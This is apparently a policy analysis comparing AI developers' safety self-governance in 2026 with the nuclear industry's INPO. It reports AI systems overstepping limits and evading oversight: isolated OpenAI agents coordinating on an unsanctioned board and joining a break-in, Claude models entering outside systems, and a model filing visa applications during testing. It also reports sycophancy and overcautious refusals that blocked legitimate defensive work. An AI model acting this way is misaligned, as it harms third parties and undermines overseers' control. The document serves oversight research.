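A shared fate also requires that firms cannot leave the industry or persuade the public that they are different. Anthropic has tried to set itself apart, and the Morningstar analyst called safety central to its brand. It did not sign the open letter or join Nvidia's alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never supported banning open-weight models, but that the government should test every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release. The disclosure of Anthropic's own three break-ins must have made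 its brand harder to defend.

The open-weight companies used the accident to set themselves apart in the opposite direction. Hugging Face said it detected the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused because its safeguards treated the request as dangerous. Nvidia cited this as proof that defenders need models they can run and adapt themselves. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack* reports that Nvidia's security alliance had 36 other members, including Microsoft and SpaceX, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. After Three Mile Island, no group of utilities could have advertised its reactors as the solution to problems with other utilities' reactors.

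Open-weight models also limit what peer pressure could achieve. A utility can shut down a reactor, and the developer of a closed model can switch it off, but nobody can trace or destroy every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Users can sometimes strip out its safeguards, too. Perrigo reports that people in the industry widely think open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to six months. In that case, even if the leading developers policed one another perfectly, others could do what they had declined to do only a few months later.

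Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, whose developers have less to fear from American courts and voters. A disaster at an American company might even help them, if the government then held back American models and foreign customers looked elsewhere. American officials can punish Chinese developers by excluding them, and Axios reported on 20 July, before OpenAI's admission, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the leading Chinese models.

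For now these competitors take little business from the American firms. Ramp, which manages business expenses, tracks which AI services its American customers pay for. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that in August only 6.4 percent of the firms that bought AI used platforms offering open models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect on OpenAI or Anthropic. A shared backlash at home would therefore still hurt the American firms most. They could form their own INPO, but it would leave out some of the developers whose accidents they had reason to fear.

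### When a rival's accident brings in customers

The sharpest difference between AI developers and the utilities of 1979 is that AI developers compete for the same customers. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose to 34.4 percent while OpenAI's fell to 32.3 percent, putting Anthropic ahead for the first time. VentureBeat reported that by February Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of head-to-head contests with OpenAI. Kharazian's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between the two firms' models "minimal".

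To see how this changes the motive for policing, suppose the invented industry has five firms instead of 50. As before, if the laggard spent another $20 million a year on care, it would cut by half a percentage point its risk of an accident that would cost it $2 billion. But now some of its customers would leave after an accident, and its four rivals would share them equally.

| What an accident does to each of the four rivals | Each rival's yearly benefit from the laggard's care | Laggard's own yearly saving from care |
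|---|---|---|
| Backlash costs $500 million, no customers move | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Backlash costs $500 million, new customers are worth $300 million | $1 million | $16 million |
| Backlash costs $500 million, new customers are worth $600 million | Minus $0.5 million | $22 million |
| Backlash costs $5 billion, new customers are worth $600 million | $22 million | $22 million |

In the third row, each rival gains $500,000 a year from the laggard's carelessness, so none of them would pay for an inspectorate to correct it.

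But the laggard would lose those customers' $2.4 billion of business on top of the $2 billion. Extra care would therefore save it $22 million a year on average, more than the $20 million the care costs, so it would reform without any pressure from its peers. Competition can do some of what INPO does, provided that customers leave a careless firm and the firm has enough to lose.

The last row is Trout's AI winter. If the backlash is bad enough, no number of new customers makes up for it, and the rivals have a strong reason to act. The hostage argument is therefore strongest for a catastrophe, but nobody has direct evidence about that case.

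Customers did not leave OpenAI after the July break-in. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the share of businesses in its data paying OpenAI went from 39.5 percent in June to 39.7 percent in July, while the share paying Anthropic went from 42.4 to 43.5 percent. By October the shares were 40.6 percent for OpenAI and 44.8 percent for Anthropic (Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Anthropic gained more, but it had been gaining for a year before the break-in. Ramp counts any business that pays anything, so its data would not show a customer that halved its spending with OpenAI. Total revenue gives no sign of such cuts either. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion by late August, up from $13 billion twelve months earlier, as You and Bye (2026) calculated in *An update on AI’s most important number*.

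So in 2026 neither mechanism seems to have worked. Losing business would have given rivals a reason to police OpenAI, and losing customers would have given OpenAI a reason to reform, but neither loss was visible after OpenAI's accident. Such an accident may even advertise the product. Holmes, Drew and Efrati, in *Why OpenAI’s Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees*, note that OpenAI's disclosure was easy to read as marketing, a boast that its models were frighteningly good, though they report that it unsettled the company's own staff.

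Competition also affects what firms spend on safety before any accident. Trout argues that they invest readily in fixing frequent faults, because customers notice them, but neglect rare catastrophes, because customers don't. He cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples included everyday harms such as biased decisions, about as many wanted more research but fewer wanted "much more". He takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the more neglected, but the wording of a question is weak evidence for that. The research organisation RAND, which examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, also doubts that voluntary commitments on AI security will be adequate under competitive pressure.

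### Secrets, sanctions and regulators

Self-policing also requires firms to know about one another's conduct, but in July OpenAI did not know what its own had led to until after the attack on Hugging Face was contained, according to Reuters' sources quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face later published a 23-page report on the break-in, while OpenAI at first offered seven bullet points, according to Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

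Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that executives at other AI companies publicly demanded more details from OpenAI. This was the closest the episode came to the pressure that chief executives apply at INPO's conference, but the demands were public, and embarrassing a competitor can also be good for business. Trout, relying on a 1983 newspaper opinion article, writes that other plant owners pushed for the settlement that ended the Three Mile Island trial early, to spare the industry more bad publicity. If AI executives had felt like hostages of one another, some might have preferred OpenAI to say less in public and more in private.

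An evaluation like INPO's would expose an AI company's training methods, and a rival could copy them. Nuclear operators did not face this risk. Developers could share accounts of accidents and escapes with less risk, since these need not reveal how to build a better model.

The developers also lack an effective way to punish one another. They have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. Nvidia's alliance left out OpenAI, but it also left out Google, which had nothing to do with the break-in, so exclusion was hardly a punishment. Nvidia could hurt a developer by refusing to sell it chips, but it has no obvious reason to turn away a large customer. Developers that agreed to punish a competitor could also be breaking antitrust law.

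INPO has the backing of a regulator that can close a plant. US officials showed in the summer of 2026 that they could delay an AI model, but Axios described their action as improvised by an administration that publicly championed deregulation and did not want to hold back American firms in the race with China. By then, the heads of the three leading developers had all called for outside testing before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States.

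The proposal closest to INPO came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory. He suggested a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model. Critics fear that such rules would mainly protect the big companies, which already have the lawyers and staff to comply. That objection also applies to an INPO for AI, since the firms setting the standards would compete with the start-ups that had to meet them.

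### Rescue, and harm beyond reputation

Even after a disaster, the other firms might not suffer much, because the government might protect them. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for people's tendency to take less care when they expect a bailout. He thinks politicians of both American parties increasingly treat AI as critical to the economy and national security, which makes a rescue more likely. Besides payments to a bankrupt company, a rescue could include favourable loans, government contracts or emergency help for victims, which would also move part of the cost onto taxpayers.

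Trout recognises that a government rescue and a public backlash are to some extent alternatives. The more certain a developer is that the public would turn against the whole industry, the less it can count on a rescue and the more reason it has to watch its rivals. A developer that expects a rescue has little reason to watch them. The government could also let the responsible company fail while helping the others, which would leave them better off than before the accident.

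The hostage argument has another weakness if the harm is as large as some people at these companies fear. City AM reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged the risk from current models to be low. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a mock warning to investors that the company's products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization". A firm could not worry about its reputation after a catastrophe like that, and the most it could lose is tiny compared with the harm.

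Executives would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, which should unite developers more strongly than the risk of losing customers. But that danger would restrain executives only if they believed their own conduct made the difference. Trout suspects that the firm willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk, much as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. The utilities formed INPO after an accident they had survived, whereas developers who expect an accident they would not survive cannot wait to learn from it. Smaller accidents like those of July 2026 could still serve as warnings.

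### Making the firms pay for one another's accidents

Developers' fates may not be linked closely enough already, so some people propose linking them by law. In 2025, Benjamin Gil Friedman suggested "shared residual liability." As Trout describes it, the rest of the industry would be collectively liable for any damage from an AI catastrophe that the responsible firm couldn't pay for. Reddy suggests the Price-Anderson pool as a model.

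In the invented industry, if each rival gains $100 million from the laggard's accident, the shared bill would have to exceed $100 million each to give them a financial reason to prevent it. A bill of $600 million each, or $2.4 billion in all, would give each rival the same $2.5 million a year at stake as when no customers moved.

Trout doubts that billing developers after a disaster would make them police one another, since the Price-Anderson pool had not had that effect on utilities before Three Mile Island. A cost that may never arrive is easy to ignore, especially for confident founders of young companies. He would instead require developers to buy catastrophe insurance in advance, so that the premium appeared in their accounts every year. Ideally they would buy it from a single mutual insurer that they owned together, as the utilities own NEIL. Because policyholders in a mutual vote for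 its board, this would also come close to letting rivals vote on one another's conduct, which is his answer to the unilateralist's curse. A legal requirement could protect the arrangement from antitrust suits.

The scheme has practical difficulties, some of which Trout admits. Commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion, a small part of what the worst accidents might cost. They struggle to price dangers nobody has thought of yet, and AI has no long accident record from which to calculate a premium. A mutual with five or six members would spread losses over far fewer firms than the nuclear pool, which collects from the owners of some ninety reactors. Developers voting on a rival's next model might also delay it for commercial reasons, and the vote would not bind a developer in China.

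Under shared liability, every large developer would have to contribute to the damages, so each would have a financial interest in the victims losing their case and a reason to keep unfavorable evidence out of court. Trout proposes a no-fault rule as a partial remedy. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, so insurers and developers would save less by fighting claims and more by preventing accidents.

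## What AI developers have built so far, compared with INPO

Shared liability and an insurer owned by the AI developers are still proposals. By early December 2026, developers had an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum and some experience of letting outsiders test their models. They also had the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September. These arrangements resemble INPO in some ways, but none of them has experienced people from one company observe and grade another's work.

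| Feature | INPO | AI developers, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | One set of criteria for every plant, stricter than the law | Each company writes its own, though the accord's signatories have agreed to work on shared ones |
| Inspectors on site | Teams of 18 to 25, including staff from other operators | Outside evaluators whom a company chooses to admit |
| Grades | 1 to 5 | None |
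| Forum of chief executives | Yearly conference where they see one another's grades | White House meetings, with no grades to compare |
| Event reports | Compulsory, with deadlines, and INPO checks that plants act on the lessons | Some sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, and a government reporting system in preparation |
| Sanction | Appeal to the company's directors, then suspension | None in the accord |
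| Insurance link | NEIL reads the evaluations | None |
| Regulator behind | The NRC can close a plant | No federal licensing, but officials have held back models |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities and helps pay for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them, and new capabilities that could endanger the public.

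That agreement does some of the job of INPO's event reports, but the Forum doesn't grade or discipline its members. It also has no evaluators to check what members do about a warning, so a member that ignored one would probably hear no more about it. After the July break-in, executives at other AI companies publicly asked OpenAI for details, which suggests they weren't getting full accounts in private, though some of them may have worked for companies outside the Forum.

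### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers came closest to peer evaluation in early summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. Nearly every model from both companies sometimes told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following their instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some tricks for getting past their rules. On questions meant to tempt a model into making things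 up, Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, so it gave few false answers but also few useful ones.

Each company had its model tested by people who had not built it. But they tested only the products, whereas an INPO team would also have examined the companies, asking who can delay a release and whether managers listen to bad news. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Testing a public model could not have revealed how executives responded to those warnings.

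Commercial rivalry also interfered. That same August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

### What METR may see

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, works more like INPO because companies have let it see internal data. In August 2026 it reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the July break-in.

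METR used internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. INPO also keeps its evidence from the public, to encourage candour, but it lets engineers from other utilities gather that evidence. Anthropic wants to keep its own evidence from people in the equivalent jobs at OpenAI or Google.

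METR is freer than INPO to criticise in public. It said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, whereas outsiders have mostly learned of INPO's criticisms through leaks and disclosed letters. But METR depends on each company's invitation, and a developer that stopped admitting it would risk only some embarrassment. A utility would risk its insurance if it shut INPO out.

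### Four layers of control

Trump and the six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon, both Forum members, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

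Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
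3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The board committee is the most promising of these. INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric's executives for nearly three years before it met any directors, whereas an AI company's auditor would report to directors from the start. The directors' power to act would vary by company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the board could not remove him against his will.

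The outside auditor looks weaker than an INPO team. No single utility can dismiss INPO, because they all pay for it together, but an AI company that disliked its auditor could presumably hire another. The auditor also has a narrower task. It assesses whether a company's controls work, much as the auditors of offshore drillers check safety management systems, but it does not have to rank the company against others. Chief executives would therefore not see the comparison between companies that made INPO's conference effective.

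The accord sets no penalty for a company that falls short and names no one to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that laws might eventually follow. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

### What has happened since September

In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. In its first action, which followed that incident, the task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

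The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director took charge of a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards. INPO's event reports go to other operators, but it is not clear whether other developers would see the warnings in Michael's system.

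The accord's commitments had no dates until the companies met the task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The December announcement names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

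*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies have no deadline for completing an audit, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover. It also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. That would give the Forum a larger role, although the six companies that had joined the Forum by 2024 did not include Nvidia or xAI.

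Under the timetable, the auditors come in a month before the standards are due, and each company writes its own. INPO's first teams also started work without finished criteria, but the criteria INPO then wrote applied to every plant. If the six companies write six different sets of standards, an auditor could pass all six companies without anyone learning which is the most careful.

### The government behind the accord

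Federal officials have more power than the accord gives them. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market while the company worked with officials to strengthen their security. For Anthropic, this was similar to an NRC order to shut a reactor.

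The NRC publishes its rules and inspection reports, so utilities could work out roughly what would get a plant closed. AI developers have less information of this kind. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". INPO could warn a chief executive that neglect would sooner or later bring in the NRC, but an AI industry body could make that threat only if its members knew what officials would punish.

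Other governments have laws they can use. California's law on frontier developers allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission impose much larger ones.

### Three plans from chief executives

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared the plans that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published in June and July 2026 with existing institutions. Amodei's proposed federal agency, which could block a release, would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration. Altman's proposed international forum would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply.

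Altman and Musk praised Hassabis's proposed standards body, which is the nearest of the three to peer evaluation. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers with their own money and under federal supervision. But the authority uses its own examiners, not staff on loan from other brokers, and it can fine or expel a firm. A close copy would have stronger penalties than INPO but less of the staff exchange through which INPO spreads good practice.

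OpenAI also published a detailed plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year, as under the accord, but the auditors would work to common standards and the law would penalise companies that failed to comply. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An agency with these powers would give a body like INPO less support than the NRC does. However, developers would have to disclose CAISI's findings, so the public would see more of them than it sees of INPO's.

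### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they sell or shut out a rival. Developers can probably share accounts of accidents with little legal risk, but if five of them jointly decided that a sixth's model was not ready for release, they might look like a cartel. Companies harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. INPO's founders faced a milder form of this problem when lawyers advised against selling NEIL's insurance only to INPO members.

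The accord cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). His involvement may reassure the companies, but it would not stop a private lawsuit. In its plan, OpenAI asks Congress or regulators to give developers "legal certainty" to share testing methods, threat information and lessons from incidents. It does not ask for permission for developers to punish one another, which a developers' version of INPO would also need.

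### Trade secrets and borrowed staff

The people INPO borrows from other utilities take home what they learn. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks watching OpenAI train a model would also take home knowledge, which OpenAI had paid to develop. Independent experts are scarce because many of the people who know how to train frontier models learned at one of the few companies that do it, and they may still own its shares or hope to return.

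Developers could rely on former employees, non-profits such as METR, or the government. OpenAI suggests that AI researchers serve "temporary tours of duty" in public service. A researcher on loan to CAISI might see inside several companies, much as INPO's borrowed operators see several plants, though each company would worry about where the researcher worked next.

They could also limit what visitors see. Much of what INPO criticised at Peach Bottom, such as horseplay in the control room, had no commercial value. Visitors from a rival could examine incident records, how releases are approved and how employees who raise concerns are treated, without learning how a model was trained. But they would miss dangers that arise in training, which may be the ones that most need expert review.

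### Measuring conduct that keeps changing

INPO can count scrams and compare plants, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. OpenAI concedes that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. Incident counts like this do not work well yet either, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will report more than one that does not. INPO reduces this problem by requiring reports and sending people to check.

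Reactors change little over decades, so INPO can review each plant fully every four years. An AI company may replace its leading model before an annual auditor finishes the report. INPO's monthly data and smaller visits would therefore suit AI better than its full reviews. The way managers respond to warnings probably changes more slowly than the models, so an evaluator who concentrated on management could keep up more easily.

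Nuclear security, one of the regimes in RAND's comparison, offers a way round part of the measurement problem. The government has never relied on voluntary commitments to protect reactors. The NRC requires armed guards at plants and has long staged mock attacks to test whether they can keep intruders out, and the results can be judged without defining good conduct. Government testers could similarly try to steal a developer's model or get one out of its test environment, while visiting peers judged the management.
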